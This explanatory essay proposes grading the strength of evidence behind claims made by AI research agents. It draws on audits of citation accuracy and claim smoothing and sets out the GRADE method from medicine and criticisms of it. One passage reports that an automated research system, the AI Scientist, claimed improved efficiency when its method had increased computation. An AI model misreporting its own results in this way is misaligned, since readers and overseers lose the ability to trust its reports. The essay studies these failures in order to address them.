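# Grading the strength of evidence behind claims made by AI research agents

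## Research agents, their claims and the case for grading evidence

A research agent is an AI system that plans searches, reads sources and writes a cited report with little human direction. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity all offer one, usually under the name "deep research", and people use them for market surveys, medical questions, legal background and literature reviews. Each report contains many claims, and those based on a single press release often sound as confident as those based on a large and consistent literature.

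Medicine has long had a similar problem, because clinical guidelines also draw many conclusions from studies of uneven quality. Its most widely used solution is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which rates the evidence behind each conclusion as high, moderate, low or very low. A similar system for research agents would have to grade text that a machine produces in minutes, on any topic, for a reader who may check none of it.

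### From question to cited report

*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity, defines deep research as a process in which an agent breaks a complex query into parts, searches repeatedly and combines what it finds into a structured, cited report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, describe one example, AI-Q, an open-source system from the chip maker Nvidia. A planner writes an outline. Searchers query the web and compress the pages they find into snippets and summaries, which researchers turn into notes with citations. An orchestrator then assembles the notes into a report and edits it. Each part is a separate run of a language model, so a fact may be rewritten several times between the web page and the reader. Hirsch and colleagues compare this to a game of telephone.

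Research agents can cite web pages after reading only search snippets from them. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) examined the logs of two agents built on recent models with web search. GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19% of the pages it cited and otherwise worked from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. Claude Sonnet 5 explicitly opened 2% of the pages it cited.

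Research agents' reports can be very long. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) split reports from GPT-5's deep research mode into statements and found an average of 142 statements and 18 sources per report. A single score for the whole report hides any variation among its statements, and a reader seldom uses all of them. Someone who wants a market size for a slide needs to know how well that one figure is supported. The natural unit of judgement is therefore the claim, a self-contained statement that a reader can check by itself. Claims that draw on several sources, as a report's main conclusions usually do, are harder to check because the reader has to compare them with a body of evidence (all the studies or sources that bear on the claim) instead of a single passage.

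### Five things to know about a claim

Suppose an agent reports that Emu3 generates better images than SDXL, and cites the paper that introduced Emu3. Emu3 builds an image piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence, while SDXL is a diffusion model, which starts from noise and refines it. This is a narrower version of a real example from Singha Roy and colleagues, in which a report concluded that the piece-by-piece approach looked more promising than diffusion in general.

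Citation support is whether the cited source backs the claim, regardless of how good the source is. The cited source backs the claim here, because the Emu3 paper contains a human evaluation in which Emu3 beat SDXL. Someone checking the footnotes would accept this citation and look no further.

Strength of evidence, by contrast, is how far the whole body of evidence justifies confidence in the claim. Here the evidence is weak. The favourable comparison comes from Emu3's own developers, and a table in the same paper gives Emu3 a lower score than SDXL on GenEval, an automatic test of how well images match their prompts. Other papers that the agent cited found diffusion or hybrid designs competitive. The citation is still faithful, and checking it more carefully would not uncover the other papers' findings.

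Whether the claim is true depends on the two models and on what "better" means, not on what anyone has published, so an independent test might later confirm it. Citation support and truth are loosely correlated. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) scored the factuality of ChatGPT's claims at 3.47 when their own citation supported them and 3.33 when only an uncited search result did. Claims with neither kind of support scored lower.

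Probability is how likely the claim is to be true given everything one knows. A reader might put it at 60%, partly because newer models tend to beat older ones, a reason the cited paper doesn't give. Two claims can also both have a probability of 60% when one has been tested by ten conflicting studies and the other has almost no evidence. Methodologists dispute whether a GRADE rating expresses a probability.

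Finally, the quality of an answer as a whole can differ from the quality of its individual claims. A user who asked which design to build on might get an excellent report that includes this weak claim, or a useless one in which every sentence is accurate. *DREAM* (2026) reports that, of three open-source agents, Smolagents Open Deep Research scored highest for writing (64), reasoning (69) and coverage of key information (76), but scored 4.8 for citation integrity because it rarely tied a claim to a specific source.

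Some benchmarks already assess different qualities of a report separately. Like the older DeepResearch Bench, *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) scores a report's depth and comprehensiveness separately from the accuracy of its citations. *DEER*, another benchmark, checks factuality, citation support and the quality of references separately, then combines them into scores for the report. These scores help developers compare systems, but they do little to help a reader judge a single claim in a report.

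### What audits have found

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues audited answers, sources and citations together. They put 303 questions to nine public AI search engines and deep research agents. Of these, 168 were debate questions from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of public controversies, and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. GPT-5 then split each answer into statements and filled in two grids, one showing which sources each statement cited and the other showing which sources actually supported it.

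Eight measures follow from this. Three concern the text: whether an answer to a debate question gives only one side, whether it does so with full confidence, and what share of its statements is relevant to the question. Three concern the sources: the share of listed sources that the answer never cites, the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports, and the share of listed sources that the answer needs. The last two are citation accuracy, the share of citations that point to a supporting source, and citation thoroughness, the share of possible accurate citations that the system gave. The table shows four of these measures for the deep research agents, in per cent, as of 27 August 2025.

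| System | One-sided answers | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 54.7 | 12.5 | 79.1 | 87.5 |
| YouChat Deep Research | 63.1 | 74.6 | 72.3 | 83.5 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 63.1 | 97.5 | 58.0 | 9.1 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8 | 90.2 | 62.1 | 13.2 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 80.1 | 53.6 | 50.3 | 27.1 |

The share of unsupported statements ranges from an eighth to nearly all, so an average for "research agents" would mean little. Some of the numbers also need caveats. The paper's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3, not 50.3. About 15% of the web pages could not be opened, so a statement resting only on one of those would count as unsupported. Perplexity's 97.5% covers only statements relevant to the question, which were under a quarter of its output. One-sidedness is partly due to how a question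 is worded, since "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" calls for only one side. The GPT-5 judge's verdicts on support correlated moderately (0.62) with human verdicts.

*DeepTRACE* appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, but its figures are now old because they describe products from the summer of 2025. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) also repeats an old figure, from 2025 work, that about 30% of statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support. Later studies use other measures, so they don't show a clear trend, but they do show which kinds of failure persist.

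Broken and invented links are the easiest to fix. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested ten models and agents, mostly from 2025, and found that 5–18% of cited web addresses did not work. Between 3% and 13% also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, so they had probably never existed. Giving three models a link-checking tool reduced the share of dead links to below 1%.

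However, a working link doesn't show that the page supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models in the spring of 2026. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the stated facts in only 39–77% of cases. The scoring was strict: an uncertain case counted as a failure, and a citation at the end of a passage had to support every uncited sentence before it. Strict scoring less easily explains the result of a second experiment. As the researchers raised the limit on tool calls (searches and page visits) from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. If this holds for newer models, an agent that gathers more of the evidence may attribute it less accurately, which is a problem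 for any scheme that rewards coverage.

The October 2026 study by Singha Roy and colleagues covers newer models and comes closest to the Emu3 problem. They call a claim "smoothed" when some of the evidence supports it but the claim is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole warrants. One model collects passages for and against each claim from the report's own sources, and a judge scores the mismatch from 1 to 5. They treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading. Depending on the question set, 23–32% of claims from two GPT-5.6 agents scored that high, as did 45–60% from two Claude agents and 85–93% from Gemini Deep Research. These shares are rough, since a person who rescored a sample of 73 claims agreed with 62% of the judge's flags.

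Two benchmarks score the evidence in whole reports, and each comes from a company whose own agent was among those tested. On *DRACO*, systems scored between 42% and 65% for citation quality, which largely means citing the primary documents that experts expected. Perplexity's own agent came first, with an overall score of 50, 70 or 76 depending on which model did the judging. The newest comparison, *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), covers nine systems, and several of its authors are from Meituan, whose LongCat agent came second overall. Scores for evidence ran from 39.6 for Qwen Deep Research to 86.1 for ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-6. The automatic evaluator picked the same overall winner (or tie) as human readers in 86% of 80 pairs of reports, but it matched them on evidence in only 59%, the lowest figure of any dimension. Agreeing on which report has the better evidence seems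 to be harder than agreeing on which report is better overall, and grading claims depends on judging the evidence.

Hirsch and colleagues traced errors in three open-source systems to the part that introduced them by checking each part's output against its input. They separated invented claims from three kinds of citation failure: relying on uncited material, leaving the citation out, and citing too little. Over 20 questions, the orchestrator, which writes or assembles the final text, introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's reports, 52.6% in MS-Agent's and all of them in TrajectoryKit's. The share of claims supported by their citations was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

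The systems also made different kinds of errors. About 70% of the AI-Q orchestrator's errors were citation failures, so the agent often had support for a sentence but lost track of it. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, made mostly fabrication errors, typically attributing a precise statistic to a source that does not contain it. A grader who sees only the finished report would find it hard to tell these cases apart, but one who has a log of the agent's work can do so. Small changes helped AI-Q. Passing the orchestrator raw snippets instead of written-up notes raised the share of supported claims by about five percentage points, as did telling it not to use uncited information.

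### A label on each claim

In its simplest form, the proposal is for an agent to attach three ratings to every claim. Source coverage is the share of the relevant evidence that the agent found and used. Freshness is how likely the evidence is to still describe the current situation. Source reliability is how much one can trust a source on the specific claim it is cited for. For the Emu3 claim, coverage would be low if the agent had relied on one paper among several. Freshness would be low if the claim is about today's image generators, since the comparison dates from 2024. Reliability would be lower because the developers tested their own model. A reader would learn all this without opening the paper. The ratings presuppose citation support, because a source's reliability does not matter if the source does not back the claim.

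*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, February 2026) makes the most direct argument for working at this level. Agents now write reports in minutes, and the slow part is working out which passage supports which sentence, what the agent ignored and where sources conflict. Existing logs record the searches an agent ran and the files it produced, but not why a given claim follows from a given passage. Adding a second AI as a reviewer often does not help, since it tends to work from the same material as the writer. The paper's example is the AI Scientist, an automated research system asked to reduce the computation needed to train a model without losing accuracy. Its method increased both accuracy and computation, but its paper still reported improved efficiency.

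Their remedy is a stored map from each claim to the evidence for and against it, which the agent checks while it writes. They propose judging such systems by four measures: provenance coverage, provenance soundness, contradiction transparency and audit effort. Provenance is the record of where a claim comes from. This position paper bases its argument on documented failures, not on a trial showing that readers with such a map make fewer mistakes. Its diagnosis fits what Hirsch and colleagues later measured.

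Better wording from the agents would help. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave agents the full text of their sources and instructions to match claims to the evidence, the share of materially smoothed claims fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5, and neither measure did nearly as much alone. But careful wording is hard to compare across 142 statements, and a hedge like "appears" doesn't show whether the agent found conflicting studies, found only old ones or barely looked. An audit trail has the opposite weakness, because the reader can find the Emu3 paper but must work out how much one developer's test is worth. GRADE is designed to make that judgement consistently.

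## How GRADE rates a body of evidence

GRADE began in 2000 as an informal collaboration among people who wanted to fix the shortcomings of health care's grading systems. According to Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues (2013) in *GRADE Handbook*, those systems mixed up the quality of the evidence with the strength of the recommendation, and did not require users to explain their judgements or say whose values lay behind them. The systems were also numerous and often out of date, which confused both writers and readers of guidelines. According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, more than 120 organisations in over 20 countries now endorse or use GRADE.

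The working group discourages "modified" versions of GRADE. Anyone who claims to have used GRADE should consider every domain (the factors that can raise or lower a rating), rate each important outcome, and describe how they found and appraised the evidence, ideally through a systematic review. A label that a research agent produces in minutes would rarely meet these conditions, so the agent could use parts of GRADE but should not call the result a GRADE rating.

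Over two decades, the guidance spread across many papers, some now outdated. *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025) gives this as the reason for Core GRADE, a series of seven papers in the medical journal *BMJ* that reduces the method to its essentials. Gordon Guyatt is also an editor of the handbook, but the working group has not formally endorsed Core GRADE. The group's official source is the online GRADE Book, which has been replacing the handbook since 2024.

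### From a question to a starting level

Reviewers first define the question by its population, intervention, comparison and outcome (PICO). "Does this drug work?" might become "In older adults with heart failure, does this drug, compared with placebo, reduce hospital admissions within a year?" They then search systematically for every relevant study and, where possible, combine the results in a meta-analysis. This produces a weighted average, called the pooled estimate, and a 95% confidence interval, which is the range in which the true effect plausibly lies.

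For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the pooled estimate is usually a risk ratio, the risk with the treatment divided by the risk without it. Risk ratios tend to be similar across groups of patients, but the absolute benefit differs. *Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hypothetical treatment with a risk ratio of 0.67 in every group. It prevents the outcome in 10 in 100 high-risk patients, but in only 1 in 100 low-risk patients. Patients care about the absolute numbers, so reviewers calculate them by applying the risk ratio to each group's baseline risk (the risk without treatment).

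Reviewers next decide what their rating is about. The working group now defines certainty as certainty that the true effect "lies on one side of a particular threshold, or in a particular range". Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 2*, offer two thresholds: the null, meaning no effect, and the minimal important difference (MID), the smallest change that patients perceive as important. If reviewers use the MID and the pooled estimate lies beyond it, they rate their certainty that the effect is important. If the estimate falls short of the MID, they rate their certainty that the treatment has little or no effect. If they use the null, they usually rate their certainty that there is any effect. This mostly avoids a judgement about what patients value, although they still need to consider the MID if the estimate is very close to the null.

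Core GRADE simplifies this step most. Earlier guidance also had boundaries between small, moderate and large effects. Guyatt and colleagues drop these from the core method because users found them difficult and they added little. The working group has also moved towards thresholds. In *GRADE Certainty Ratings*, Hultcrantz, Schünemann and colleagues replace the group's earlier categories of "contextualization" with a plain statement of the threshold or range that the reviewers chose.

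Study design sets the starting level of certainty. Evidence from randomised controlled trials, which assign treatments by chance, starts at high. Evidence from non-randomised studies starts at low, because people who get a treatment often differ from people who don't, and statistical adjustment may not remove the difference (residual confounding). Some methodologists dispute these fixed starting points. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes an exception for harms that only treated people can suffer. A study of more than 97,000 outpatient colonoscopies found 0.85 bowel perforations per 1000. Perforations hardly ever happen spontaneously, so the study needs no comparison group and counts as high-certainty evidence.

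### Five reasons to lower the rating

A serious problem in any of five domains usually costs one level, and sometimes two.

**Risk of bias** is the risk that flaws in the design or conduct of studies have moved their results away from the true effect. Common flaws in trials are poorly concealed allocation of patients to groups, a lack of blinding (patients, doctors or assessors know who got which treatment) and missing outcome data. Core GRADE users classify each study as low or high risk and check how much weight each set carries in the pooled estimate. If high-risk studies carry more than about 55% or 65% of the weight, reviewers usually lower the rating. If low-risk studies carry a fair share, reviewers compare the results of the two sets and leave the rating unchanged. They use all the studies if the results are similar, because the flaws probably had little effect, and only the low-risk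 studies if the results differ. In a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, high-risk trials suggested that the drugs shortened hospital stays by 4.4 days and low-risk trials by only 1 day, so the reviewers relied on the low-risk trials.

Reviewers choose where to draw the line between low and high risk of bias. Guyatt and colleagues describe three reviews in which the threshold for high risk was one, two and three serious flaws, respectively. They consider a threshold of three too lenient, but concede that nobody knows how often a risk of bias turns into actual bias.

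**Inconsistency** is unexplained variation in results between studies. Reviewers check how far apart the estimates are, whether their confidence intervals overlap, and whether the estimates fall on different sides of the threshold. The I² statistic gives the percentage of the variation that chance does not explain, but it can mislead. A review of pain relief after knee replacement pooled 13 trials with an I² of about 95%. Because 12 of the 13 favoured the treatment, reviewers who only want to know whether it reduces pain at all have no reason to lower the rating. They should lower it if the threshold is a minimal important difference of 10 points on a 100-point pain scale, because five trials fell below that and eight reached it. If reviewers predicted a difference between groups of patients in advance and the data credibly support it, they rate each group separately.

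**Indirectness** is a mismatch between the question and the available studies. The patients may be younger, the dose higher or the comparison treatment worse than the one doctors would use. Relative effects seldom vary much between groups of patients, so reviewers lower the rating only if they expect the effect to differ substantially. Surrogate outcomes are the most common reason to drop two levels. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of kidney disease, where early studies of new treatments measured calcium and phosphate instead of the fractures and heart attacks that matter to patients.

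Evidence can also become indirect when conditions change after a study. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from covid-19, and the World Health Organization recommended them. Then the omicron variants spread, and laboratory tests showed that the antibodies neutralised them much less well. This did not make the trials any less well conducted, but the guideline panel now treated them as very indirect evidence and strongly recommended against the drugs.

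**Imprecision** is uncertainty due to chance, usually because there are too few patients or events. The rating drops if the confidence interval crosses the chosen threshold, and it usually drops two levels if the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm. A review of lower steroid doses for vasculitis (inflamed blood vessels) estimated 21 fewer deaths per 1000 patients, with an interval from 60 fewer to 36 more. With a minimal important difference (MID) of 10 deaths per 1000, this interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm, so the rating drops two levels.

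Early trials that report large effects often fail to replicate, so reviewers make a further check for such effects. If the interval stays clear of the threshold but the treatment appears to cut the risk by more than 30% or 40%, they calculate the optimal information size. This is the number of patients a single well-planned trial would need to detect a modest effect, typically a 20% or 25% reduction in risk. If all the trials together have fewer patients than that, reviewers still lower the rating.

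**Publication bias** arises when studies stay unpublished because of their results. Guyatt and colleagues cite an analysis of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published as though they were positive. Reviewers seldom have a regulator's files, so they look for indirect signs, such as a set of small studies all funded by industry. They can also draw a funnel plot, which charts each study's result against its precision. A gap where small unfavourable studies should be suggests that some are missing. Statistical tests of the plot need at least ten studies and still produce both false positives and false negatives. Reviewers therefore record publication bias only as "undetected" or "strongly suspected", and lower the rating only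 when it is strongly suspected.

### Reasons to raise it

Non-randomised evidence can move up from low if it hasn't already lost a level. The most common reason for raising it is a large effect, which confounding is unlikely to explain entirely. The suggested cut-offs are a risk ratio above 2 or below 0.5 for one level, and above 5 or below 0.2 for two. Observational studies found that the odds of sudden infant death were about 4.5 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs, which justifies raising the rating by one level.

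A dose-response gradient, in which more of the treatment or exposure goes with more of the effect, can also raise the rating. But a gradient can mislead when another cause of the effect increases along with the exposure. Several studies found that the more coffee people drank, the more likely they were to develop pancreatic cancer, but the cause was smoking, because heavier smokers also drank more coffee.

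The GRADE Working Group also allows rating evidence up when confounding works against the observed effect. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients and those patients still do better than others, the true benefit is probably larger than the measured one. Of the reasons for rating evidence up, Core GRADE covers only large effects and dose-response gradients.

CLARITY Research's *Core GRADE* Q&A page says that ratings should reflect the raters' informed overall judgement. The final level isn't quite a matter of adding and subtracting, because several problems may each be almost serious enough to lower the rating by a level.

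### What the four levels mean

GRADE's official definitions of its levels have changed, and old definitions are still in use. *Short-Term Weight Gain after Tonsillectomy Does Not Lead to Overweight*, a systematic review whose authors consulted the working group's website in October 2023, gives the older wording. *Consensus recommendations of three-dimensional visualization for diagnosis and management of liver diseases* gives the newer one. The table paraphrases both and adds the phrases Core GRADE recommends for describing results to readers.

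| Level | Older definition | Newer definition | Core GRADE phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Further research is very unlikely to change confidence in the estimate | The true effect is close to the estimate | The treatment improves the outcome |
| Moderate | Further research is likely to affect confidence and may change the estimate | The true effect is probably close, but could be substantially different | It likely improves the outcome |
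| Low | Further research is very likely to affect confidence | The true effect may be substantially different | It may improve the outcome |
| Very low | Any estimate is very uncertain | The true effect is probably substantially different | We are very uncertain whether it improves the outcome |

The older wording is mostly a forecast of whether further research will change the estimate, while the newer one concerns how close the estimate is to the truth. If a treatment has only a few flawed studies and nobody will ever study it again, the estimate will never change, but it may still be badly wrong. The newer definition of "very low" is also odd if taken literally, because it means the estimate is probably wrong, which is a stronger claim than that nobody knows. Under the threshold definition, reviewers can be highly certain that a drug prevents some deaths while having little idea how many.

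### One rating per outcome, and a separate recommendation

Reviewers rate certainty for each outcome because the same trials can provide better evidence for some outcomes than for others. A lack of blinding can easily distort patients' reports of pain, but it makes little difference to whether someone records a death. Long-term quality of life is also harder to follow up than survival, so more of the data may be missing. When a guideline needs one overall rating, panels usually use the lowest rating among the outcomes critical to the decision, according to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*.

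Panels also judge whether a recommendation should be strong or conditional (also called weak). This depends on the certainty of the evidence, the balance of benefits and harms, what patients value, and factors such as cost and feasibility. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy for a type of advanced lung cancer. High-quality evidence shows that this extends life by a few months on average, but it also has unpleasant side effects. Because patients could reasonably refuse it, a panel may make only a weak recommendation. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) reserves strong recommendations for evidence of high or moderate certainty, except in special circumstances.

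Research agents can state an effect, such as "this drug reduces admissions", or make a recommendation, such as "you should take this drug". A certainty rating applies only to the statement of effect.

### A worked example

Suppose reviewers want to know whether a drug, compared with placebo, reduces hospital admissions within a year in older adults with heart failure. They find six randomised trials with 7,000 participants, and the pooled risk ratio is 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 0.93). All the numbers in this example are invented.

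Of every 1000 people on placebo, 100 went into hospital. With the drug, the expected number is 100 × 0.80 = 80, so the absolute effect is 20 fewer admissions per 1000. The same calculation for the two ends of the interval gives 69 and 93 admissions, or 31 fewer and 7 fewer. The reviewers set the MID at 10 fewer admissions per 1000. Because 20 is more than 10, they rate their certainty that the drug has an important benefit.

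The trials are randomised, so the evidence starts with a rating of high. Two of the six trials did not conceal allocation properly and count as high-risk, but they carry only 30% of the weight, and their combined risk ratio (0.78) is close to that of the other four (0.81). The reviewers therefore keep all six and do not lower the rating for risk of bias. They do not lower it for inconsistency either, because the individual risk ratios run from 0.71 to 0.88 and their intervals overlap widely. The participants were about five years younger than the patients in the question, but the reviewers have no reason to think that the drug's relative effect changes with age. The trials also counted admissions directly instead of using a surrogate, so the reviewers do not lower the rating for indirectness.

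The reviewers lower the rating to moderate for imprecision because the interval, from 31 to 7 fewer admissions, crosses the threshold of 10, so the benefit might be too small to matter. They lower it by only one level because the interval doesn't include any harm. The risk reduction of 20% is too modest to require a check of the optimal information size. Six trials are too few to test a funnel plot for publication bias, but most had public funding and the trial registries show no others, so the reviewers record publication bias as undetected. The final rating is moderate, and they write that the drug likely has an important benefit.

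The table shows what happens if they choose a different threshold and change nothing else.

| Threshold (fewer admissions per 1000) | Statement they rate | Does the interval (31 to 7 fewer) cross it? | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the null) | The drug reduces admissions | No | High |
| 5 | The drug has an important benefit | No | High |
| 10 | The drug has an important benefit | Yes | Moderate |
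| 25 | The drug has little or no benefit | Yes | Moderate |

If the threshold is 25, the estimate of 20 falls below it, so the reviewers rate the opposite conclusion and again arrive at moderate. A reader who sees only "moderate" can't tell whether the drug likely helps or likely doesn't. A research agent therefore has to attach each label to one exactly worded claim, because rewording the claim may change the label even if the evidence stays the same.

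The threshold also affects ratings in real reviews. In another analysis of corticosteroids for pneumonia, Guyatt and colleagues report 29 fewer deaths per 1000 patients, with an interval from 52 to 6 fewer. The rating drops with an MID of 10 deaths but not with an MID of 5. People have to decide how many deaths matter, because the trials don't supply an MID, and Guyatt and colleagues say this choice should reflect the values of patients or the public.

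The rating also depends on baseline risk. In healthier people, if only 20 in 1000 would be admitted to hospital without the drug, the same risk ratio means 4 fewer admissions per 1000, with an interval from 6 to 1 fewer. The whole interval is below an MID of 10, so the reviewers would have high certainty that the drug makes little or no difference to this group. If the original risk ratio of 0.80 had come from equally consistent cohort studies, which follow people who did and didn't happen to take the drug, the evidence would have started at low certainty. The effect is too small to raise that rating, so it would stay at low for the claim that the drug reduces admissions at all and fall to very low for the claim that it prevents at least 10 per 1000.

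## Are GRADE's rules justified?

The reviewers of the invented heart failure drug followed GRADE's rules and arrived at moderate certainty. Anyone who relies on such a rating accepts an argument with four premises:

1. Reviewers can rate the strength of evidence without asking how plausible the claim was beforehand.
2. The design of the studies sets the level at which the rating starts.
3. Each serious defect lowers the rating by one level, or occasionally two.
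4. The final level tells readers how confident to be.

Philosophers and methodologists have objected to all four rules. Some of their objections have good answers, and criticism of the starting levels has led the GRADE Working Group to change its guidance.

### Grading evidence without prior belief

Bayesians start with a probability for a claim and adjust it as evidence arrives. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the adjustment:

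P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H), the prior, is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence, and P(H|E) is its probability afterwards. P(E|H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the probability of the evidence whether or not the hypothesis is true.

*What confidence should we have in GRADE?* (Mercuri and Baigrie, 2018) argues that this theorem matches how people sensibly treat evidence and that GRADE's rules do not. In its example, a guest wonders whether Diana, a stranger, plays the piano. Few people do, so the prior probability is low. The guest then sees a grand piano in Diana's sitting room. To use invented numbers, suppose that 10% of people play, and that 30% of players and 2% of non-players own a grand piano. Of every 1000 people, 30 players and 18 non-players own one, so the probability that Diana plays rises from 10% to 30 in 48, or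 about 63%. Seeing her perform at a concert would raise it to nearly 100%, while learning that she has red hair would not change it. If Diana were known for elaborate practical jokes, both the piano and the concert would raise the probability less. How much a piece of evidence matters depends on how much it changes the probability, whatever method produced it.

Mercuri and Baigrie's medical example is a drug that may prevent strokes by reducing blood clotting. A review finds one well-conducted trial with 2,000 participants, in which the drug cut the risk of stroke by 20%. They take this to be high-certainty evidence under GRADE. A reader who knows that many medical findings fail to replicate might hesitate, but GRADE provides no way to take that general knowledge into account. More trials with the same result couldn't raise the rating either, because high is the top level.

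Then a second, equally good trial finds that the drug increases the risk by 20%. Reviewers would lower the rating to moderate or low for inconsistency, but Mercuri and Baigrie ask whether the rating would now apply to the estimate of benefit or the estimate of harm. A Bayesian who began undecided would be undecided again. If two observational studies then showed 10% and 30% fewer strokes, and laboratory work showed how the drug prevents them, the Bayesian would lean slightly towards benefit. Mercuri and Baigrie see no clear way for GRADE users to include this evidence.

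The example is less damaging to GRADE than it looks, because reviewers following the rules would reach a conclusion close to the Bayesian's. If 5% of the comparison group had strokes, a trial of that size would give a 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio of roughly 0.53 to 1.20, so reviewers would already lower the rating for imprecision. They would also pool the two conflicting trials and get a risk ratio close to 1. With a minimal important difference as their threshold, they would rate the statement that the drug makes little or no difference, and they would have little certainty even in that.

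Another of Mercuri and Baigrie's cases is harder to answer. A randomised trial in the *BMJ*'s Christmas issue, which is known for jokes, reported that remote prayer for patients with bloodstream infections shortened their fevers and hospital stays, even though the prayers were said after those stays had ended. GRADE reviewers would start by rating this evidence high and might lower it to moderate because the data are sparse. Yet Mercuri and Baigrie doubt that any supporter of GRADE has even low confidence in the effect. People reject it because no known mechanism could produce it, and GRADE's domains don't explicitly cover implausible mechanisms.

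A defender of GRADE can reply that a grade measures the weight of the evidence, not the probability of the claim. The distinction comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who argued in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) that new relevant evidence always adds weight, even if it lowers the probability or leaves it unchanged. An undecided reader with no evidence might give the stroke drug a 50% chance of working and still give it 50% after the two trials, but the second estimate has more weight because it is based on results from 4,000 people. The prayer trial likewise adds some weight to the evidence about a claim that remains very improbable. On this view, a panel rates the evidence and readers bring their own priors, so people who disagree about prayer can still agree on the rating.

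However, GRADE ratings don't measure only weight in Keynes's sense. A conflicting trial adds weight but lowers the rating for inconsistency. The older definition, a forecast about further research, was closer to weight, but the threshold definition, which Hultcrantz and colleagues trace to 2017, sounds much more like a probability. A reader therefore can't be sure whether "high" means "very likely true" or "thoroughly studied".

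In medical reversals, where later research overturns an accepted practice, one of the two meanings can apply without the other. Mercuri and Baigrie mention two reversals that supporters of randomised trials often cite. Observational studies had suggested that hormone therapy benefited women after the menopause and that vitamin E benefited people with heart disease, and randomised trials later contradicted both. These cases don't count against GRADE, since reviewers would normally have rated the observational evidence as low.

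Reversals of trial results are more awkward. In 2001 a randomised trial in Leuven, Belgium, found that tight control of intensive care patients' blood sugar, using insulin to keep it in the normal range, cut deaths in the unit from 8.0% to 4.6%. In 2009 NICE-SUGAR, an international trial with about four times as many patients, found that tight control increased deaths within 90 days from 24.9% to 27.5%. The Leuven trial had made the case for tight control much stronger, even though the benefit probably did not hold for intensive care patients in general. Careful reviewers would have noticed that the trial took place in one hospital, was not blinded and ended early. But some trials without these defects will also give misleading results by chance, so one reversal does not prove that a rating was wrong. Only a comparison across many rated claims can show whether "high" is too generous.

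### Starting from study design

An evidence hierarchy ranks kinds of study by how prone they are to bias. GRADE's has only two steps, with randomised trials above observational studies. In *Down with the Hierarchies*, Stegenga (2013) argues that medicine should abandon all such rankings, including GRADE's.

Stegenga mainly argues that hierarchies rank ideal types of study, while reviewers have to work with real ones. In an ideal trial, randomisation makes the two groups alike in every other cause of the outcome, so any difference in results must come from the treatment. In a real trial, a single round of randomisation probably balances some of the other causes but may not balance them all. Many trials are also poorly conducted or reported. Stegenga cites a review of 107 trials of one treatment, 85% of which did not make clear whether allocation was concealed, and another of 127 trials, only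 15% of which reported how they had randomised.

Trials can also go wrong in ways that have nothing to do with randomisation. GlaxoSmithKline ran a trial called RECORD after smaller studies suggested that its diabetes drug rosiglitazone caused heart disease and death. The main outcome combined all deaths and hospital admissions from any cardiovascular cause. This probably included many events unrelated to the drug, which would make any harm harder to see. Admissions also depend on local customs and costs, which added noise because the trial ran in dozens of countries. The participants were 99% white and unusually healthy, with heart attacks at about 40% of the rate in comparable people outside the trial.

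Stegenga adds that the best kind of study depends on the question. A trial can show that a treatment works for its participants, but not that it will work for a different group of patients. Trials are also poor at detecting harm, because their designers choose participants, outcomes and analyses that make a benefit easier to find. Most serious harms are discovered only after a drug is on the market, usually through observational reports.

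GRADE's other domains deal with some of these problems. Reviewers could lower the rating of a trial like RECORD for indirectness because its participants were much healthier than the patients who would take the drug. Core GRADE also makes an exception for harms that only treated people can suffer, which concedes part of Stegenga's point. He replies that if so many other properties matter, GRADE has in effect given up the hierarchy, and the starting level is left over from it. He thinks it would be better to assess all the relevant properties of a study before assigning a level. Quality assessment tools, which are checklists with up to 35 items, already work this way, although he finds problems with them too.

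Whether this argument succeeds depends on what it means to rank trials above observational studies. Jerkert (2021), in *On the Meaning of Medical Evidence Hierarchies*, distinguishes four ways to interpret that ranking.

| Reading | Meaning | Fit with GRADE |
|---|---|---|
| Non-overlapping | Every trial gives stronger evidence than every observational study | Poor, because reviewers can lower one and raise the other until the order reverses |
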